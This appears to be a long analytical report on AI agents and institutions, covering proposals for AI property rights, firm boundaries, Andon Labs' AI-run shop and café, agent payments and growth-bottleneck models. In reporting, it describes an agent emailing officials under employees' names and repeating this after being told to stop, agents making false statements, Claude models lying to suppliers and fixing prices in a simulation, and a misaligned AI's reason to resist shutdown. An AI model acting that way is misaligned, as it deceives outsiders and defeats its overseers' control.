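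Owners can also use prices to decide where AI systems work. If a company charges its own departments $5 for an hour of chip time, only departments that expect to earn more than that from it will buy. Salib and Goldstein reply that no owner can gather all the scattered information that market prices reflect, and that an AI system may know better than its managers what it should do. Yet a developer that rents out its models can already see what outside customers will pay. The objection is stronger where a competitor would pay the most, since OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to build rival ones. A law requiring developers to serve competitors on equal terms could address this without giving AI systems any property.

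The American evidence applies even less well to AI. The gain Hornbeck and Logan measure came from ending costs that enslaved people bore. They note that with ordinary capital there is generally no need to count costs beyond those the owner bears, such as wear. If AI systems have no experiences, freeing them would bring no gain of this kind. If they can suffer, the gain might be very large, but it would go to them and not raise human incomes.

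### Trade as a reason for peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues separately that the same rights would make violent conflict less likely. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain a misaligned system, which gives the system a reason to resist and people a reason to strike first. In the paper's model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would do better if neither did.

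A peace treaty would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after an attack. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for impatience would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth only a fraction δ of the one before, even an endless series is worth no more than 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With daily trades, peace could survive even if both sides valued gains a year away about 20% less than immediate ones, but with one trade a year, both sides would need almost perfect patience.

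Even with trade, a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking. The argument also applies only to moderately powerful AI systems. In Filan's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib agrees that the argument fails for a system so powerful that it has nothing to fear from people.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to privacy, self-improvement or unlimited copying. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) adds that a system with rights could still have an off-switch, because existing law balances rights against other interests through due process. But a hearing takes time, and a system that expects to lose would still have some reason to resist.

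### What would be left for people

AIs' share of the economy might grow past half. An AI system needs no food or housing, so it could reinvest a larger share of its income than most people do. Suppose AIs start with 10% of all wealth and increase their wealth by 10% a year, while human wealth grows by 3% a year. AIs would own half of all wealth after about 33 years and 90% after about 67.

Salib and Goldstein think people could still earn a good living by trading with AIs that were better at every job. Suppose an AI could repair a server with an hour of chip time that would otherwise earn it $50. It would gain by paying a person anything less than $50 to do the repair. But if chips became so plentiful that the hour was worth only $1, it would pay less than $1. Comparative advantage therefore keeps some trade going but doesn't guarantee a living wage. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade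 could end if AIs were short of something people need to survive, such as energy.

They would address inequality by taxing large fortunes, whether people or AIs own them, and redistributing the money. They take no firm position on giving AIs a vote, and point out that foreign companies keep their property in most countries without being able to vote. The greater danger for people is that wealthy AIs would gain political influence even without a vote, as the richest families of medieval Venice did, and use it to keep taxes low. A government would find it much easier to introduce such taxes while AIs still owned little.

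## How far AI agents can work without new institutions

The strongest argument that AI needs no institutional change is that agents can work inside companies, which already have the legal powers agents lack. Managers can largely choose who does a company's work, so they could let agents design a product, write its software, order the parts and negotiate the price in the company's name. A company with 50 employees could in principle produce as much as one with 5,000 without any new laws, and its suppliers might see no change except larger orders.

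The argument still relies on courts, banks and property law, and claims only that rich countries need no new ones for AI agents.

### Coase's question

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate production so well that a carpenter, for example, could sell each hour of work to the highest bidder. He answered that using a market is costly, because a buyer has to find sellers, compare prices and agree on terms for every job. Inside a firm, one employment contract replaces many small bargains, because the employee agrees to follow a manager's directions within certain limits. Managers make more mistakes as they take on more, so a firm stops growing when organising one more transaction internally costs as much as arranging it through the market.

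Let c be the cost of doing a job inside the firm, m the cost of managing it, p an outside supplier's price, and t the cost of finding the supplier, bargaining and checking the result. The firm does the job itself when

c + m < p + t.

Suppose a furniture maker needs drawings for a chair. A design studio would cost $2,300, including $300 for the work of dealing with it. An employee would cost $2,450, including $250 of a manager's time, so the firm hires the studio. If an AI agent can produce the drawings for $100 and checking them costs $200, the firm will make them in-house instead. But the studio can use agents too. If it cut its price to $150, and the furniture maker's own agent cut the cost of dealing with it to $50, the firm would go back to the studio. AI could therefore make firms larger or smaller, depending on whether the cost of doing work in-house or the cost of buying it falls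 more. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) add in *The Agentic Economy* that agents bring new costs, such as correcting their errors and keeping records that an auditor can follow.

Work that a company brings in-house needs very little law. At a furniture maker, an agent that draws a chair can pass the file to another agent that works out how much wood it needs, without an invoice or a contract. If the drawing is wrong, a manager corrects it without going to court. The company still buys wood and electricity from outside suppliers and sells chairs to customers, and those transactions depend on ordinary commercial law.

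### AI laboratories

An AI developer can bring more of its work in-house than almost any other firm, because its main product is software and its agents can write software. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), which draws on a company securities filing. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

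Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. However, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported in November.

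Writing far more code doesn't necessarily make progress much faster. If an engineer used to spend five hours writing a change and one hour deciding what to write and checking it, an agent that writes instantly makes the whole job at most six times as fast. The experiments that follow may also have to wait for chips. These limits come from inside the firm. Neither company needed a new law to give most of its programming to AI, which is good evidence that institutional change isn't necessary, at least in software.

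### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses, has tried the same thing in settings where agents must deal with landlords, suppliers and passers-by. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna chose the shop's name, Andon Market, as well as its stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and picked the staff. In *On Running a Real Business*, posted 13 days after the opening, Luna reported consignment deals and a new book club.

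Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon and its revenue far below the cost of running the AI. Customers had to order by telephone from Luna, which misheard the name of the reporter's soda as "lollipops". Andon Labs chose telephone ordering because it wanted customers to experience buying from an AI (Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*), so the experiment's design may explain some of the lost business.

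The human clerk, Felix Carson, called Luna a "decent manager" but felt he was almost running the shop himself. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, an AI-generated summary of news reports, lists worse errors, including false statements about signing leases and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan.

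Luna took months to recommend dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy but forgotten it, so it gave only warnings and extra training until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and reconsider. People at the company reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried out the dismissal in August. Luna suggested a replacement who had missed the first interview, according to Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*.

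### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also signed the lease for a Stockholm café, which opened in mid-April 2026 with an agent called Mona in charge. Mona read the lease and made a list of tasks, including registering the food business and paying a $13,000 deposit. It arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and hired two baristas.

The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. More than a quarter of that seems to have come from two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

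Costs were much higher. *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that a starting budget of 300,000 kronor had fallen to 18,486 by June. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026) gives a smaller budget of just over $21,000 and says one-time setup costs took much of it. Trade was weak later in the year, which setup costs do not explain. In November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

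Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes for a menu of fresh sandwiches. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and placed ten orders with another supplier in 48 hours. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs says Mona forgets what it has already ordered because the model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. After Andon Labs replaced Google's Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a barista found that Mona checked stock much more closely. Even so, when Nextgov/FCW's reporter visited, most of the menu was unavailable. Mona had also scheduled a Sunday delivery for 5 a.m., when nobody was there to let the driver in.

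Some of Mona's mistakes wasted outsiders' time. It applied for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the sketch back. It also emailed the alcohol licensing office under an employee's name to get a faster reply, and did so again under another name after Andon Labs told it to stop. Willison (2026) argues that such experiments are unethical because suppliers and officials never agreed to take part, and that a human should approve any action that affects outsiders.

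### Missing ability and missing legal standing

A more capable agent would have avoided some of these problems, while others arose because an agent is not a person in law:

| Problem | Would a more capable agent solve it? | Would legal capacity solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten policies and repeated orders | Yes | No |
| A delivery to a locked café | Yes, by choosing another time | No |
| Too few customers | Perhaps | No |
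| Signing a lease | No | Yes, but a company can already sign |
| Employing staff | No | Yes, but a company can already employ them |
| Logging in to services that require a personal digital ID | No | Only if the issuer accepted agents |

The digital ID is BankID, which many Swedish services require and which belongs to an individual human. Mona could apply for outdoor seating because that police website did not require it. A consortium of private banks controls BankID (Fortune, 2024), so the banks would be central to any change that let a company give an agent limited use of it. Until then, an employee with the right authority can log in for the company.

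Andon Labs employs all the workers at both businesses and guarantees their pay. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg 2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says the café also passed a Swedish labour inspection. The AI agents' lack of legal standing caused delays and some dishonest emails, but the known losses came mainly from weak sales, bad purchasing and the cost of the AI.

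Two small businesses are limited evidence, especially when the company running them benefits from publicity. Luna also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, although Anthropic already had stronger models. Agents do better at simpler businesses. Petersson doubts that people could run the vending machine in Anthropic's office much better than its agent does. But when about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to another of his agents at the same time, it recorded some purchases it had not made, then ordered everything the night before the deadline.

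### Paying and proving who is buying

The simplest way for an agent to pay is with its company's card, as Luna does. The bank treats the company as the customer and can limit spending on the card. Cards work less well for very small payments, because the fees can exceed the price. A seller may also be unable to tell a customer's agent from a fraudster's program.

Several companies introduced systems for these cases in 2025:

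- Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent attaches a digital signature to its requests, and the seller checks that the signature belongs to an approved agent.
- Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed "mandates". A user who will be absent signs one in advance that sets out what the agent may buy and on what terms, so that the seller and the payment company can check the purchase against it.
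- With Coinbase's x402, a seller's computer answers a request with a price. The agent pays in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a dollar, and repeats the request to receive the goods. This suits an agent that wants one weather forecast for a tenth of a cent.

These systems let an agent identify itself and pay, but the user or company behind it is still normally responsible for the purchase. Private companies could design them without new legislation, although they are useful only where enough sellers accept them.

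It can still be hard to prove what the user asked for. In an example from Fortune (2026), a user wants an agent to look for a shirt for 15 minutes without buying anything or letting another agent buy. The article proposes that software turn this request into precise rules for the user to approve, and that every company involved record the same reference number for the task. If an agent bought a shirt anyway, investigators could see whether the software had misunderstood the request or a later agent had ignored the rules.

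Better records would help settle who bears the loss. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but it is unclear how far this protects someone whose own agent misread an instruction. Businesses can agree in advance, by contract, which of them would bear the loss.

A company is also responsible for how its agents negotiate. Petersson told Sources that in Andon Labs' simulated vending-machine market, Claude models lied to suppliers and fixed prices with rival agents far more often than other leading models did. Price-fixing between companies is illegal, so a company that lets agents negotiate needs to check their messages as well as their spending.

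### Where an all-machine firm meets human institutions

A company with human owners and a workforce made up entirely of AI agents and robots would still need somewhere to put its machines. A landlord might ask for a deposit or a guarantee from the owners, and building a data centre would require local permits that other projects have failed to get. The company could generate some of its own electricity, as xAI did in Memphis, but it would then need fuel and perhaps an air permit.

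The company would also need customers, who can refuse to deal with machines. The clerk at Andon Market told Sources that shoppers commonly tried to bargain with Luna for a discount. In some fields the law requires a qualified human. An AI agent can calculate the loads on a bridge, but American states generally require a licensed engineer to take responsibility for the plans.

A customer who fell ill after eating at Mona's café would probably first bring a claim against Vectorview AB, which The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* identifies as the café's operating company. An all-machine company would face such claims too. American courts generally require a company to appear through a licensed lawyer, so an all-machine company would have to hire a human lawyer even if its agents wrote every argument.

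American anti-money-laundering rules also generally require a bank to identify each human who owns at least 25% of a company and one human with significant responsibility for managing it. The owners could let agents make every payment, but one owner would probably have to be listed as the manager on the bank's form.

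## Whether slow institutions limit the speed of an AI takeoff

The economist Gérard Roland, in *Fast-Moving and Slow-Moving Institutions* (2004), built a theory of institutional change on the difference in how fast institutions can change. Political institutions, such as electoral rules, can change almost overnight in a revolution. Legal systems change more slowly, because a legislature can replace a statute in a day but the new one works only if people broadly accept it. Social norms, which Roland counts as institutions, usually change slowest, since nobody has the authority to change them. For example, Congress could pass a law in a single vote that allows companies run entirely by machines to open bank accounts, but it could not make customers trust those companies.

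In this theory, values drift for decades until the laws no longer fit them, and then the laws change suddenly, much as pressure along a fault line ends in an earthquake. Roland also uses the theory to explain why countries often gain little from copying foreign laws, since they cannot copy the habits that made those laws work. The theory does not predict how many years these changes take, and it has exceptions, such as how quickly people stopped tolerating smoking. But it suggests that some parts of the response to AI will move faster than others. A law letting an AI system prescribe drugs could pass within months, while doctors and patients might take years to rely on the system.

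### Half a century of electric motors

The economic historian Paul David made the electric motor the standard example of a technology that arrived long before its main benefits. American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with one in 1883 (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Electricity supplied just over half of the power used in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929 (David and Wright 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*).

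In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the power to the machines. All the shafts turned even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building. The first factory owners to buy electric motors mostly used them to turn the same shafts, so they gained little. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and eventually they put a motor on every machine. They could then use lighter, single-story buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and repair one section while the others kept running.

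American manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

Part of the delay was institutional. Electric utilities had to escape regulation by individual towns before they could build large regional networks, and electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914. But David and Wright blame the slow start mostly on old factories that still worked too well to be worth replacing. They credit the surge of the 1920s partly to the end of mass immigration, which made labour expensive and gave firms a reason to reorganise. So electrification is good evidence that firms need time to redesign their work, but weaker evidence that laws or culture held them back. AI has an advantage over the electric motor because most offices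 can use it on computers they already own.

### When one input cannot keep up

A simple model shows how much a slow institution could matter. Let X be the amount of work that AI systems can do, and let Z be the capacity of everything that has to wait for people and institutions, such as permits, court rulings and negotiations. Output is

Y = 1/(a/X + (1 − a)/Z).

Suppose a is 0.9 and X and Z both start at 1. A typical project then takes 0.9 years of work and 0.1 years of waiting for approval, and the economy finishes one project a year. If AI makes the work ten times as fast, the project takes 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19 years, so output rises to about 5.3 projects a year. Even if the work took no time, approval would still take 0.1 years, and output could not exceed 10 projects a year. Computer scientists use the same formula, Amdahl's law, to calculate how much a faster processor can speed up a program.

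The limit is Z/(1 − a), so it rises only as fast as Z does. If Z grew by 2% a year, an economy with unlimited AI would first jump to nearly ten times its old output and then grow by 2% a year. Institutions would then determine the growth rate, even though they account for only a tenth of the time at the start.

This result depends on how easily people can replace one input with the other. A more general version of the formula is

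Y = (a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·Z^ρ)^(1/ρ),

which gives the first formula when ρ = −1. When ρ is higher, more AI work can make up for a shortage of Z. For example, companies might settle disputes through a private arbitrator instead of a court, or test a product in a simulation that regulators accept. With Z fixed at 1, output is:

| AI work (X) | Hard to substitute (ρ = −1) | Easier to substitute (ρ near 0) | Perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) |
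|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 63 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 501 | 900 |
| Unlimited | 10 | no limit | no limit |

Nobody has measured ρ for AI and institutions. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) borrows a range of about −1.2 to −0.14 from studies of how easily American firms substitute capital for labour. In this model, unlimited AI would raise output less than sevenfold at the lower end of that range, but could raise it by a factor of about 14 million at the upper end. The model therefore helps clarify the disagreement but cannot settle it.

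Erdil and Besiroglu also use a version in which resources can move between tasks. If AI takes over 90% of tasks and ρ is −1, they find that output rises 100-fold instead of tenfold. Everyone who used to do the automated tasks can help with the remaining 10%, which makes Z ten times as large. This assumption is reasonable for jobs such as nursing or building, given time for training, but less so for institutions. A government could retrain thousands of programmers as planning officers, but they would not shorten a 60-day period for public objections.

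### Seven years of a drug's ten

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, three for research and seven for trials and approval. If AI makes the research 100 times as fast but trials and approval take as long as before, the research takes about 11 days and the drug still takes slightly more than seven years.

However, a long wait does not by itself limit how many drugs arrive each year. If AI found 100 times as many promising drugs and all of them could go through trials at the same time, patients would wait seven years and then get 100 times as many new drugs each year. In practice, trials would run short of volunteers, doctors and reviewers well before a hundredfold increase. Hiring more reviewers would ease that shortage but would not shorten the wait, which only a change in the procedure could do.

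Waiting slows growth if each advance depends on the one before. Suppose each generation of a technology doubles productivity, and engineers need experience with one generation to design the next. With a ten-year cycle, productivity grows by about 7% a year. Cutting the cycle to seven years raises this to about 10%, which is a large improvement but still far too slow for the economy to double every year.

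### The slow view and the adoption figures

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than the technology does. They do not think AI is weak or that progress will stop. They chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to using it. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, while defenders of existing professions and rules take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously.

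In medicine, for example, they argue that someone who points out that trials take years has correctly found the obstacle, but should then ask how to make trials faster. Their position is less pessimistic than it first seems, since it treats Z as something people can raise. The essay announces a new research organisation and does not estimate how fast institutions can change. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are also sceptical that machines will free people from organisations, and argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

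By late 2026, AI was spreading quickly among US businesses from a low base. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes, and by late 2025 about 10% did (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then widened the question from producing goods and services to any business function, which raised the figure to about 18%. By December 2026 it was about a quarter (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Large firms use AI more. In the October figures, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49 (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

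More workers use AI than these figures suggest, though many use it only a little. In a Gallup survey cited in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), 40% of American employees reported using AI at work in 2025, up from 20% in 2023. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

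In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, and judge that its effect on national productivity has so far been small.

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used a language model to score companies' annual reports and estimate how deeply they rely on AI. American law forbids materially misleading statements in these reports. In 2025, 11% of the companies had built AI deeply into their operations and another 10% used it in production, up from 5% for the two groups together in 2022. Two-thirds of these companies were in technology. Profit margins followed a J-curve, lower at first and higher among the firms that had adopted AI most deeply, but revenue per employee did not differ. This resembles the early electric factories, where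 owners paid for motors before they had worked out how to use them. The link between AI adoption and margins is only a correlation, though, and profitable firms may find it easier to invest in AI.

These figures fit the slow view, but they do not show that institutions are the cause. A firm may avoid AI because the tools make too many mistakes in its work or because it has little use for them. Yu and colleagues list insufficient accuracy as a cause of slow adoption, along with the difficulty of reorganising and the fear of new risks. Most of the surveys also cover work done with models much weaker than those on sale at the end of 2026.

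The gap between expert forecasts for human-level AI and for full automation probably reveals little about how long institutions will take to adopt AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They write that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey told researchers to consider feasibility rather than adoption in both cases, so the 69-year gap probably shows how much question wording affects such forecasts.

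### Why change could come faster

AI can do some of the work of adopting AI. Firms that bought electric motors needed engineers to redesign their factories, and such engineers were scarce. Appel and colleagues cite the economist Anton Korinek's point that AI itself could now do this kind of work. They also note that AI reached in two years a level of use that took the internet about five. However, they found that some firms may first have to spend heavily on gathering and organising the information that AI systems require.

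Governments could use AI in the same way. An agent can draft an environmental report or check an application in minutes. If half of the approval time in the model is such paperwork, removing it would double Z and raise the limit on output from 10 to 20. The other half might be hearings, elections or objection periods, which exist to give people time to think and respond.

The reward for reform also grows as AI improves. In the model, doubling Z raises output by only 5% when X is 1, but by 98% when X is 1,000. In the second case, a country that kept slow approvals would be giving up almost half of what it could produce, so its voters and companies would have much more reason to demand change. But the people who control the approvals may lose from reform even if the country gains, as in Acemoglu's model of rulers who block technology.

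Rivalry between countries adds to the pressure on institutions to adopt AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely that regulation will prevent explosive growth, because most major countries would have to hold back together for decades. They expect efforts to restrain AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also point to Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery and skilled workers at home. That example is stronger evidence that a country cannot keep a technology from its rivals than that rivals will adopt it quickly, since French mills took decades to use British machines well. Rivalry can also take a long time to produce reform. China lost a war to Britain in 1842 but began a thorough reform of its government only in 1901.

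Most of the economy might not have to change, because a small, fast-growing sector could outgrow the rest, as in Hanson's model of growth modes. If AI-run companies produced 1% of output and doubled in size every year while everything else grew by 2% a year, they would produce half of all output after about seven years. One permissive country could be enough to start this if AI companies could move there.

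How fast an AI-run sector could grow depends partly on who buys its output. AI-run companies could grow without many outside customers if they mostly made chips, robots and power equipment for each other. But if they mainly sold services to hospitals, schools and governments, they could not double their output every year for long unless those customers changed too. In either case they would need land, minerals and electricity, and the wait for power lines and grid connections in the United States is already long.

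### Four cases of fast reform

Meiji Japan changed its formal institutions in about a decade. In 1868 rebels overthrew the shogun, the country's military ruler, in the emperor's name. The new government abolished more than 250 feudal domains in 1871, introduced conscription and a national land tax in 1873, and ended the samurai's hereditary incomes in 1876. American and European warships had made the danger of weakness obvious, civil war had removed the old rulers, and the reformers could study institutions that already worked abroad.

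Habits and skills took longer to change. Primary-school enrolment was about 28% in 1873 and did not pass 90% until around 1902. Critics complained that a civil code based largely on French law would undermine the Japanese family, and a revised code took full effect only in 1898, the sort of difficulty Roland would expect. Income per head grew by roughly 1.5% a year between 1870 and 1913, and about half of Japanese workers were still in farming in 1920, so the economy took off far more slowly than Japan carried out its reforms.

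Shenzhen is a better example of what one permissive place can do. In August 1980 China approved rules for special economic zones, where foreign companies could invest on favourable terms and managers had more freedom to hire and dismiss workers. In December 1987 the city auctioned the right to use a plot of land while the constitution still forbade such transfers, and the national legislature amended the constitution four months later. According to official figures, Shenzhen's economy grew 20.7% a year from 1980 to 2019, doubling about every three years and eight months.

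Roland credits China's success partly to its habit of trying reforms in a few places first. The Shenzhen experiment did not require officials elsewhere to change how they worked, and neighboring Hong Kong supplied money and experienced managers. But Shenzhen was adopting existing technology, and it sold much of its output to countries with open markets. Household registration, which controls access to many public services, changed much more slowly. In 2020, about two-thirds of the city's residents still had no local registration. A similar zone for AI would need foreign chips and customers, and other governments could block access to both.

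The United States turned its industry to war production within about four years. From August 1940 a new government body, the Defense Plant Corporation, built factories at public expense and leased them to private companies. Congress let officials negotiate contracts without competitive bidding, and carmakers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Real GDP rose by roughly three-quarters over the same period.

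The government made this possible by taking the financial risk and guaranteeing sales. Some of the growth also came from putting millions of unemployed people to work. Even so, people needed time to learn how to run the new plants. Ford began building its bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, in 1941 but did not reach its goal of a bomber an hour until 1944. Racial attitudes changed even more slowly. Roosevelt banned discrimination in defence industries in 1941, but the armed forces stayed segregated throughout the war.

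Of these cases, Covid-19 vaccines are the closest to the drug example. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, and the United States followed on 11 December. Trials and approval took less than a year, though they normally take many years.

Companies developing Covid-19 vaccines ran stages of testing in parallel, and regulators reviewed results as they arrived. Governments paid for large-scale manufacturing before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Regulators still required large trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration asked for about two months of safety data after the last dose. Trials also finished quickly because Covid-19 was so common that enough volunteers caught it within months. A trial of a drug to slow Alzheimer's disease would take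 years under any rules, because the disease develops slowly. Getting vaccines to people was slower than approving them. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, and many people in rich countries refused one.

All four cases are successes that people remember because they were unusual, so they show what is possible rather than what usually happens. In each, a government with enough authority badly wanted a result. War and disease also gave officials a goal that almost everyone understood, whereas voters disagree about whether they want an AI takeoff. Governments can act just as quickly against AI, as the United States did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

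Even these reforms would be slow in an economy that doubled every year. The Meiji government ended the samurai's incomes about eight years after it took power, and such an economy would double about eight times in that period. Emergency measures on the scale of the vaccine programme could keep up for one product at a time, but officials would have to repeat them for thousands of products and rules.

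### AI research and the wider economy

AI research depends on fewer outside institutions than medicine or construction does. A developer can let its agents design and run experiments on its own computers without permission from a regulator, customer or neighbour. Institutions limit AI research mainly through the supply of chips and electricity.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, spending on computing grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms get three times as much out of the same computing. Effective computing power therefore grows about 11-fold a year. If refused permits and a lack of power lines stopped spending from growing, cheaper computing and better algorithms would still increase it 4.5-fold a year. Growth would slow severely but not stop, although algorithms might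 improve more slowly if researchers had fewer chips for experiments.

It is less clear that AI systems can do all of the research. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The developers' own figures are mixed, with Anthropic reporting much more automated research than Google DeepMind. If people still have to choose the questions, their judgement slows research inside the laboratory, but a better model can replace that judgement without a legislature having to act first.

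AI could therefore become far more capable while the economy grew only somewhat faster. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. Capability would build up like the strain in Roland's fault line, and a late reform could then release a lot of growth at once. In the model, an economy with X at 1,000 and Z at 1 produces about 10, and a reform that raised Z to 5 would increase this to nearly 50.

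Slow adoption of AI can also slow AI research, even where no law restricts it, because developers fund research with revenue from customers and capital from investors who expect more revenue later. If hospitals, banks and factories were slow to buy AI services, investors would eventually provide less capital. A developer could delay this by earning money in the few industries that adopt AI quickly, such as software.

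### How AI could damage institutions

So far Z has stayed the same or risen, but AI could also reduce it. If the amount of AI work, X, rises a hundredfold to 100 and Z falls by half, output reaches 4.8 instead of 9.2. If Z instead falls by 90%, output ends up slightly below where it began.

Institutions could slow an AI takeoff by becoming congested. Suppose a planning office can review 1,000 applications a year. If agents make applications almost effortless to write and the office receives 5,000, its backlog grows by 4,000 a year, and useful projects wait behind careless ones. Courts have already seen a small version of this problem. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Offices could charge higher fees or use AI to screen applications, but screening errors would deny people a fair hearing.

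Concentrated power is harder to correct. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the usual vision of AI, in which autonomous systems outperform people in more and more fields, tends to concentrate power, resources and decisions in an engineering elite. They prefer systems that help people work together. They do not measure this tendency. Competition among developers weakens the tendency, and cheap models that anyone can run weaken it further. But if a few companies came to control most AI labour, they could shut out newcomers, as Venice's leading families did. Growth might continue for years before the loss of competition began to slow it.

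Such damage is a reason to want AI to spread more slowly. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that decides how fast to expand a possibly dangerous technology that nobody can withdraw later. Society learns about the danger both by using the technology and by waiting. The company cares too little about harm to others and may know things the regulator does not. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on each period's expansion that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, gives the best result in the worst case. They add that slower expansion leaves more time to build institutions.

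Court backlogs also slow technology, but they are a poor substitute for such a limit because they delay safe products as much as dangerous ones and do not change in response to new evidence. The model also assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap. A government could enforce it at home, but companies in rival countries could keep expanding unless their own governments agreed to similar limits.
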